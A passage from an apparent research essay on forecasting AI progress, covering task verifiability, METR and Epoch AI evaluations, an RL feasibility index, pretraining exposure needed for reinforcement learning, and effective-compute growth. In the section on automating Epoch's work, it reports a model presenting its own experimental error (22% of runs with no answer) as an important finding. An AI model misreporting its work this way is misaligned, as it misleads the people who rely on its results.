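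If this explanation is right, a checker has little effect until somebody trains a model with it. The evidence is limited, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived and might have missed a change in the trend.

Programming and mathematics don't always improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on subject-specific versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both subjects have good checks and plentiful data, so a forecaster who knew only this could not have predicted which company would lead in each.

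### Work that people have to judge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested tasks with and without checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. One task in METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A clock and a test of the finished model are enough to score it.

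The results were worse on tasks that need human judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated evaluation designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while designs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Evidently a design could be close to this bar, or just above it, without being useful to METR's researchers.

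METR's results support the claim that models are currently better at checkable tasks. They are much weaker evidence about which kind of task models are improving on faster, because METR measures performance on checkable tasks by how long the tasks take people and on hard-to-verify tasks by staff ratings, and there is no way to convert one measure into the other. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

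In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work. They graded the output against the standards for human employees, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The best two models averaged 65% and did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

Some of the failures were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though its prompt included many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. A shortage of examples therefore doesn't fully explain that failure, although examples in a prompt can't replace training on thousands of them.

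One exception was a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Someone still has to look at a chart to judge it, so this task became solvable without a perfect automatic check.

In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A forecast based on benchmark scores would have missed most of that gap.

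These tests compare easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks more directly than the mathematics results do, but they don't isolate the effect of checkability. Open-ended tasks also tend to require more background knowledge and more steps, and less of the relevant material is public. A fairer experiment would take tasks of similar length and familiarity, build automatic checks for a random half of them, and train the same model on that half. If the model then improved much more on those tasks than on the rest, the checks would be the likely reason.

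### Benchmarks favour what a program can score

Wei supports the verifier's law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. Wei also observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, since a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the argument, because results from benchmarks that are almost all easy to check cannot show that hard-to-check tasks take longer.

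The selection also makes progress look broader than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides how easily results can be checked, so verifiability can explain only part of the gap.

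In software security, too, it is easier to count discoveries than to find out how much they matter. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that the number of known vulnerabilities has grown much faster than the number that attackers are known to have exploited.

### An index of what models could practise

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to rate tasks by how well models could learn them through reinforcement learning. Their RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in 894 occupations. Language models rated the tasks using instructions that experts in reinforcement learning helped write.

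A task that needs a human body, such as laying stone, scores zero. This removes 43.9% of the tasks. The models rate each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- how objectively someone can verify the result;
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting;
- how much of the relevant information is visible;
- how varied the task is;
- how long a chain of decisions it requires;
- how quickly and in how much detail feedback arrives;
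- whether software can reach the necessary tools directly;
- whether the task leaves behind something to inspect.

If *S* is the average of the eight ratings, the task's score is

$$\text{RL} = \frac{S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

An average rating of 7 therefore gives a score of 67. The rating depends on the occupation as well as the task, so "Draft written correspondence" gets a different rating for a legal secretary, who mostly follows templates, than for a chief executive.

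Each occupation's score is an average over its tasks, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers have the highest, at 76, followed closely by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Travel agents and tax preparers score about 71. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56, and construction occupations average 8. Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations score zero.

Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all tasks, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with these ratings, mainly because both are low for physical work. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink counted only the tasks that a computer could do, the correlation fell to 0.38, and it was slightly negative with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings.

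Editors, physicists and writers are among those who score high on present exposure and low on the new index, because a model can save them time but their work is hard to check or simulate. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers score low on present exposure and high on the new index, because their work involves little text but instruments quickly show whether a decision was right. If future progress depends more on checks than on text, models should improve more at tasks like theirs than present exposure suggests.

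Nobody has yet tested the index against later progress. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list a comparison with actual automation as a next step. They found that scores from three different language models had correlations of at least 0.965 across occupations, but this only shows that the scores agree with one another, and they could all contain the same errors.

Averaging the ratings is also a problem, because a task with the lowest rating for verification and a 9 on everything else would score 78, more than any occupation on the list. By Wei's and Karpathy's reasoning, a model could hardly learn such a task through reinforcement learning, because it would have no signal of which attempts were good. Averaging may help explain why mental health counsellors score slightly above the median, although the instructions give psychotherapy as an example of work whose results are hard to verify.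 The median is also low, because so many jobs are physical.

We also can't predict from a high score when a model will be able to solve the task. Building a practice environment has a fixed cost, so a company may never build one for a task that few people do or that pays badly.

### Factoring is easy to check and still hard

Keles, a programmer who writes about verifiability, offers a counterexample to the claim that models can learn any task whose answers can be checked perfectly. A computer can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding them can be extremely hard, and a wrong answer gives no hint of how to improve. Keles concludes that a useful check has to measure progress, as in chess or programming, where a learner can compare two attempts and find out which was better.

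Wei's fifth property already covers part of this objection, and the law applies only to tasks that are possible to solve. Wei's remark about averaging doesn't help much here, because if a model never factors any large number, its average score over a thousand numbers is still zero.

Keles overstates the difficulty in one respect, since mathematicians have found patterns that make factoring much faster than trying every possibility. A developer could also ask a model to write a faster factoring program instead of asking it for the factors, then rank its attempts by their running time on numbers of moderate size. Whether a task gives a learner graded feedback can therefore depend on how the developer sets it up.

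### Extending checks to looser tasks

Uncheckable tasks can also become checkable. In mathematics, models can now translate ordinary proofs into a formal language, which allows more proofs to be checked automatically. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that such translation is changing the field. But the translation has to be faithful, and Keles points out that even a perfect proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant.

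For essays, designs and research plans, developers can write a rubric of specific things a good answer should contain and have another model grade answers against each item. The RL Feasibility Index's verification ratings account for such methods. If these methods work well, models could start to improve at loosely defined tasks nearly as fast as they have at mathematics.

So far, the evidence that models are good enough graders is mixed at best. In a direct test of this skill, METR found that models score philosophical arguments less well than people do. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a grader marking a similar model's work. A rubric can also reward the wrong things. Hong and colleagues suspect that models earned much of their 65% on the easier items, such as proposing a promising research direction, and lost marks on turning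 it into a workable experiment.

The method can still work despite grading errors if the model already solves the task often enough. In the earlier example, a checker that wrongly accepted 1% of bad answers still gave mostly correct training data when the model succeeded 5% of the time. On tasks the model almost never solves, most of the answers that checker accepted would be wrong. A biased grader would do worse than these figures suggest, because training would teach the model to repeat the mistakes the grader accepts.

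## What must pretraining supply before reinforcement learning works?

A model must already solve some of its practice problems occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. In most experiments, earlier training therefore had to teach the separate steps of a solution and something about the setting of the problems. Nobody knows how much of this training is enough for a large model, because the controlled measurements come from small models and artificial problems. But a developer can test whether a particular model is ready by having it attempt the practice problems many times.

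### The arithmetic of rare success

The table applies the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, to 64 attempts at a problem.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Problems out of 10,000 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 9,988 |
| 1% | 47% | 4,744 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 620 |
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 64 |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 6 |

If every attempt at a problem fails, even a perfect checker doesn't help, because it marks them all wrong without showing which came closest. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in one reinforcement learning algorithm, a problem's average weight in training is exactly the probability in the middle column. Many other algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, compare attempts at the same problem, so a problem that the model solves every time contributes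 nothing either.

Making more attempts is an inefficient way to make up for a low success rate. At a success rate of 1%, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.001% it needs about 69,000. Better training before reinforcement learning can help far more. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem about 0.0006% of the time. If mid-training raises the success rate on each step to 60%, the model solves the problem 0.6% of the time, and its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 0.04% to 32%.

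### How much exposure a new setting needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated all of their data so they could measure the effect of pretraining data. They used a program to build arithmetic word problems, set in places such as zoos and schools, each from a network of linked quantities. They therefore knew how many operations each problem required and could put the same calculation in a different setting. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which made lucky guesses unlikely to count.

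In the main exposure experiment, most of the pretraining problems were about zoos and had 2 to 20 operations. Problems about schools had only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Reinforcement learning then used about 200,000 problems with 2 to 20 operations, half of them about schools.

With 0% or 0.1% pretraining exposure to school problems, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' ability to them. With 1% exposure, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining data contained none with more than two. Pass@128 improved by up to 60 percentage points.

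The team tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, so the minimum could be anywhere in that range. It also depends on what the examples contain and on the problems used in reinforcement learning, as other experiments with the same kind of model showed:

| School problems in pretraining | Share of school problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, with 2 operations | 50% | No transfer |
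| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 0% or 1% | Minimal transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 10% | Pass@128 rises by over 76 points |

Exposure of 0.1% was enough when the examples included long problems, perhaps because long problems show how the school vocabulary fits into a longer calculation. A forecaster cannot apply one percentage to every kind of material, because the minimum varies, as it does for learning facts.

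### Problems just beyond what the model can do

Zhang and colleagues also tested which problems help during reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, it could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths.

Reinforcement learning on problems with 7 to 10 operations soon stopped increasing rewards because the model could already solve them. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations also made little progress because the model almost never succeeded. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best, improving pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations by up to 42 points. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128,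 regardless of which problems were used for training.

Reinforcement learning can succeed on a hard task even if the model initially scores zero on it. The model could hardly ever solve problems with 15 to 20 operations, but after practice on slightly easier ones, it could solve many of them. A forecaster should test easier versions of a task as well as the task itself.

The size of the gain from reinforcement learning also poorly predicts the final model's performance. When the team varied the share of longer problems in pretraining, reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped most at a share of 20%, adding more than 22 points on the hardest problems. Models pretrained on a larger share of longer problems gained less from reinforcement learning but still ended up better.

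### Mid-training as preparation

Mid-training can bring problems into the range where reinforcement learning works. Zhang and colleagues split the same computation budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning in different proportions, using mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They counted six reinforcement learning attempts at one problem as equal in computation to mid-training on about 20,000 tokens.

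Pass@1 was highest with 80% of the budget on mid-training for new problems of the same length, and with 80% on reinforcement learning for problems with 15 to 20 operations. On these harder problems, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. But once the budget reached the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens, nearly as much as all of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the harder problems.

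The stages can also overlap. Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles, mixing mid-training data into the end of pretraining and all of reinforcement learning. Overlapping the stages gave higher pass@1 and pass@16 than separating them, with the same total computation. A test of the model just before reinforcement learning would not measure the effect of data added later.

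Experiments on more ordinary text also suggest that the right data can matter more than a larger model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. Some runs from these early checkpoints did not improve at all, and the 18% figure excludes them.

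Reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH benchmark. Using a model with four times as many parameters raised the starting score but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased the gain, with less than a third of the larger model's pretraining computation. This is some of the most direct evidence that data composition affects how much reinforcement learning can achieve, although it covers only one subject and two model sizes.

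### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

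Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model solves each of 40 problems in half of its attempts, each of another 50 in 3% of its attempts, and a final 10 never. Its pass@1 is 21.5% and its pass@128 is about 89%. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 95% on the 40 easier problems and to 40% on 30 of the harder ones, but the model stops solving the other 20 harder ones. Pass@1 rises to 50%, while pass@128 falls to 70%.

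Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, stays within the original model's limits. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend those limits.

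Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion using a task unlikely to be in any pretraining data. They invented 25 operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16 for removing repeated neighbouring letters. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. They tested the model on problems using operations that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

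Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three operations and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. But on the easiest problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in their study.

The practice problems had to combine operations. Reinforcement learning on single operations left accuracy near zero on combinations of three or more. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) finds that models that had practised two mathematical skills separately usually could not solve problems that needed both. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

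Zhang and colleagues' experiments reconcile most of these findings, because both patterns appeared in the same small models. Pass@128 improved on longer problems that pretraining had not covered, as long as the practice problems were of suitable difficulty. It did not improve on problems that pretraining had covered well. Pretraining had probably also covered many of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks well.

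Another explanation, from Bansal and colleagues, is that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning causes the narrowing. In their experiments, pass@32 fell slightly when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning but rose when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models narrowed without a separate fine-tuning stage. The original model might also have caught up if Bansal and colleagues had allowed more than 32 attempts.

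Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow before concluding that a model lacks an ability. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model found short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 before. Someone who tested the original model 100 times would probably call this a new ability, but after 100,000 tests they might call it an existing ability that training made reliable. A forecast depends more on whether the original model succeeds often enough for training to start improving it.

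The methods a model has already learned can also limit what reinforcement learning achieves. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles. One worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the result, and one picked either direction at random. All three scored about 80% on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forwards version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards version at about 50%, while the version taught both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95%. None of the models developed a new method. Their similar scores before reinforcement learning did not predict how much their later results would differ.

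### A forecast made before training

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements that would reveal more than an ordinary score. The first is "full-solution support", or how often the model solves the whole problem when it makes as many attempts as the developer's budget allows. The second is "primitive coverage", or the model's success rate on its weakest necessary step when someone supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. For example, a model that performs three steps correctly 99%, 95% and 40% of the time has a coverage of 40%.

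Together, the measurements give three regimes:

| Regime | Solves whole problems | Performs the separate steps | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Yes | Yes | Higher pass@1, with little change over many attempts |
| Composition-limited | Rarely or never | Yes | Large gains if some attempts succeed; otherwise the model first needs examples that combine the steps |
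| Acquisition-limited | Rarely or never | No | Little or no gain until other training supplies the missing steps |

If a model solves whole problems but seems unable to perform the steps, the test is probably flawed. The model may be using another method or have memorised the answers.

To make a forecast, a developer would collect correct solutions to a sample of problems, divide them into steps, take both measurements and record the expected regime before training. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a solution and measuring how often it finishes it. Van Adrichem and colleagues used similar hints to predict the scores of larger models, but here they show where a model gets stuck.

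Qu tested the idea on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 71234 into 12347, and G then turns that into 42347. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave the models different initial training and had them attempt each of 150 problems 64 times, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. Each cell below shows pass@64 before reinforcement learning, followed by pass@1 afterwards.

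| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3%, 17% | 2%, 23% | 9%, 40% |
| F and G separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 48% | 0%, 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18%, 45% | 63%, 98% | 7%, 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 53%, 87% |

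Both Qwen models performed operations F and G almost perfectly when tested separately, but this was not enough for reinforcement learning to work. With a hundred examples that combined the two operations, some attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning then worked.

Predicting improvement whenever pass@64 was above zero, and failure otherwise, would have been right in 17 of these 18 cases. The exception was Gemma after separate lessons in F and G. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000, and the 9,600 attempts in the test would have included no successes about 64% of the time. Predicting failure therefore requires many more attempts than predicting success.

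The value of the other measurement, primitive coverage, is less clear. Models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples could use G within a longer solution but almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether primitive coverage improves on a forecast based on full solutions. It may be more useful for deciding what to teach a model that never succeeds.

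### Problems with the same score can respond differently

Two problems with equal success rates may not improve equally. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and tracked its success rate on each. Success rates rose steadily on some problems but stayed flat or fell on others that had started at a similar level. They call a problem's response to further training its learnability. Learnability was fairly consistent when they repeated the training with different sets of problems, and training on only the most learnable 41% gave the same final accuracy in 3.6 times fewer steps.

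To estimate learnability more cheaply, they train the model briefly on a small sample of problems and test it on all of them before and after. Their score is

$$s = (1 - r_{\text{early}})\,\max(0,\ r_{\text{late}} - r_{\text{early}})$$

where *r* is the success rate on a problem early or late in the short run. A problem that goes from 10% to 40% scores 0.27, and one that goes from 80% to 95% scores 0.03. The success rates ranked the problems much as a full training run did, with correlations of 0.94 for the early rates and 0.88 for the late ones. However, the score depends on the difference between the two rates, which is harder to estimate than either rate. It also applies only to one model and training method, so a developer would have to repeat the short run after changing the pretraining data.

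### From small experiments to large models

The arithmetic of rare success applies to models of any size, and there is also direct evidence that training on combined problems works in larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after training on two-part problems, compared with 40% after training on single ones. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78% compared with 58%.

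The number of parts alone does not determine how hard a combination is to learn. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Models learned solutions that split the work evenly between two parts before they learned ones that required a long chain of steps.

The 1% figure is much less likely to carry over. One per cent of K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would be 151 billion, far more text than exists on most specialised subjects. Large models probably need a smaller share, since larger models can learn facts that appear less often in their data, but nobody has measured how the minimum share needed for reinforcement learning changes with model size. Real pretraining data also contain many similar settings, so a model may know something useful about a setting that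 its corpus barely mentions.

Real tasks are also harder to divide into steps than operations on strings, and there may be several good ways to solve them. Counting successful attempts doesn't require dividing the task or knowing the training data, but it becomes expensive for long tasks. If one attempt costs $10, making 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems costs $640,000. Detecting a success rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 attempts, or $3 million.

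## Can a forecast be given a calendar date?

Yes, but the date can easily be wrong by a year or more. A forecaster has to estimate how much additional effective compute a task requires and how fast effective compute grows, and both estimates are uncertain. Several well-known forecasts predicted that progress would come later than it did. One reason is that developers obtain new data for the tasks they most want models to solve.

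### From scale to date

If a task requires *R* times as much effective compute as the best current model used, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Suppose tests of small models with hints suggest that a task needs 100 times the current effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the wait is ln(100)/ln(15), or about 1.7 years. If the true requirement could be ten times smaller or larger, the wait is between 0.85 and 2.55 years. A hundredfold uncertainty about scale becomes only a threefold uncertainty about time, because each additional factor of ten takes the same 0.85 years.

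The forecaster also has to decide whether the date means the end of training or the public release. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 6.9-point gap is about six months of progress at that pace.

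### How fast effective compute grows

The figure of 15 combines two estimates, a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 2.5-fold yearly growth in chips. The first comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability and then separated the effect of computation from that of better methods:

1. They looked at three families of Llama models. Within each family, the models shared a training recipe and differed mainly in computation. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training FLOPs.
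2. They used this slope to remove the effect of computation from the scores of leading models. The remaining improvement was 0.297 a year.
3. They calculated how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement. The answer is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope. Using one family at a time gives yearly gains of 4, 5 or 20 times, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50 times.

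Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of chips added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is only a rough guide to the size of a training run, because developers also use chips for experiments and serving customers. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

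| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in training computation | Growth in effective compute | Years to a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low estimate) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1 (no growth) | 6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 50 (high estimate) | 2.5 | 125 | 1.0 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about two-thirds of the 15-fold growth. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a similar estimate of 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026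 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and some of them set new performance records. This is hard to reconcile with the low estimate in the first row, which assumes no improvement in algorithms.

Ho and colleagues' measure of algorithmic progress includes improvements in training data, such as better mathematics texts. A forecaster who multiplies the sixfold gain by a separate allowance for better data would therefore count some of the improvement twice. The sixfold figure is also an average over many benchmarks. Data selection saved Mizrahi and colleagues far more computation on questions about school science than on questions about pronouns, so effective compute can grow at different rates for different tasks.

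The yearly gain also depends on the scale at which it is measured. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the previous year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. When the company tests the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the old methods need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The right figure is 3.3 if training runs will keep growing and 2.5 otherwise.

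### When the growth rate changes

The formula assumes constant growth, but the pace of progress has changed at least once in recent years. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, pointed out in late 2026 that the speed-up came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving roughly twice as fast in late 2025. A trend in the best score across all companies can therefore hide changes at individual companies.

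The rate at which pretraining loss falls has changed even more abruptly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

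The rate makes a large difference to a forecast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and its latest internal model has a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about 1.5 years to reach 0.70 and 2.4 years to reach 0.68.

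Even if we could correctly predict when a model would reach a given loss, we would not know which tasks it could do. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Radar Digital reports that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores has not sped up as much as improvement in its loss, and that researchers disagree about why.

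Progress could speed up further if AI does more of the research. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50%, because the company presumably also gave its researchers more computation for experiments. Outsiders would find this dispute hard to settle. METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

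Such a change can matter as much as the required scale. In the example of a task that needs 100 times as much effective compute, the wait falls from 1.7 years to 1.1 if the logarithmic growth rate doubles after six months.

### The record of dated forecasts

The best-known failed forecast concerns MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict future scores on it. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast.

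Minerva's result was partly due to its training data. Google made Minerva by training its PaLM model further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. The model also chose its final answer by majority vote over many attempts. A forecaster who extrapolated from general-purpose models would have missed both changes.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores more systematically, in two steps. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, from its release date. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. In tests on past data, this method's forecasts of the best models' scores had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from the date and 11.9 when predicting them from training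 computation. However, some of these forecasts were for only two months ahead.

In February 2025, they published forecasts for January 2026 on two benchmarks with checkable answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to fix in real software, and Cybench consists of computer security challenges. They made one forecast for models with a simple set of tools and another for models with the best available tools and prompts.

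| Benchmark | Forecast with simple tools | Forecast with the best tools | Reported scores by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | About 76%, with ten attempts per challenge |

The higher forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly good, about 6 points above the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower forecast, which assumed simple tools like those Anthropic used, was much too low. The comparison is not exact, because Pimpale and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 messages. The Cybench score is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and allows ten attempts, which makes the test easier. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models, which use more computation to answer each question.

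A forecast of a date is less precise than a forecast of a score. Pimpale and colleagues expected models with the best tools to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, but their 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, they expected models to match human experts in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in date.

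In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast ten milestones for 2026, giving five an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five a 20% chance. It scored the forecasts in August.

| Field | 80% milestone | Status in August | 20% milestone | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not reached |
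| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from reached |
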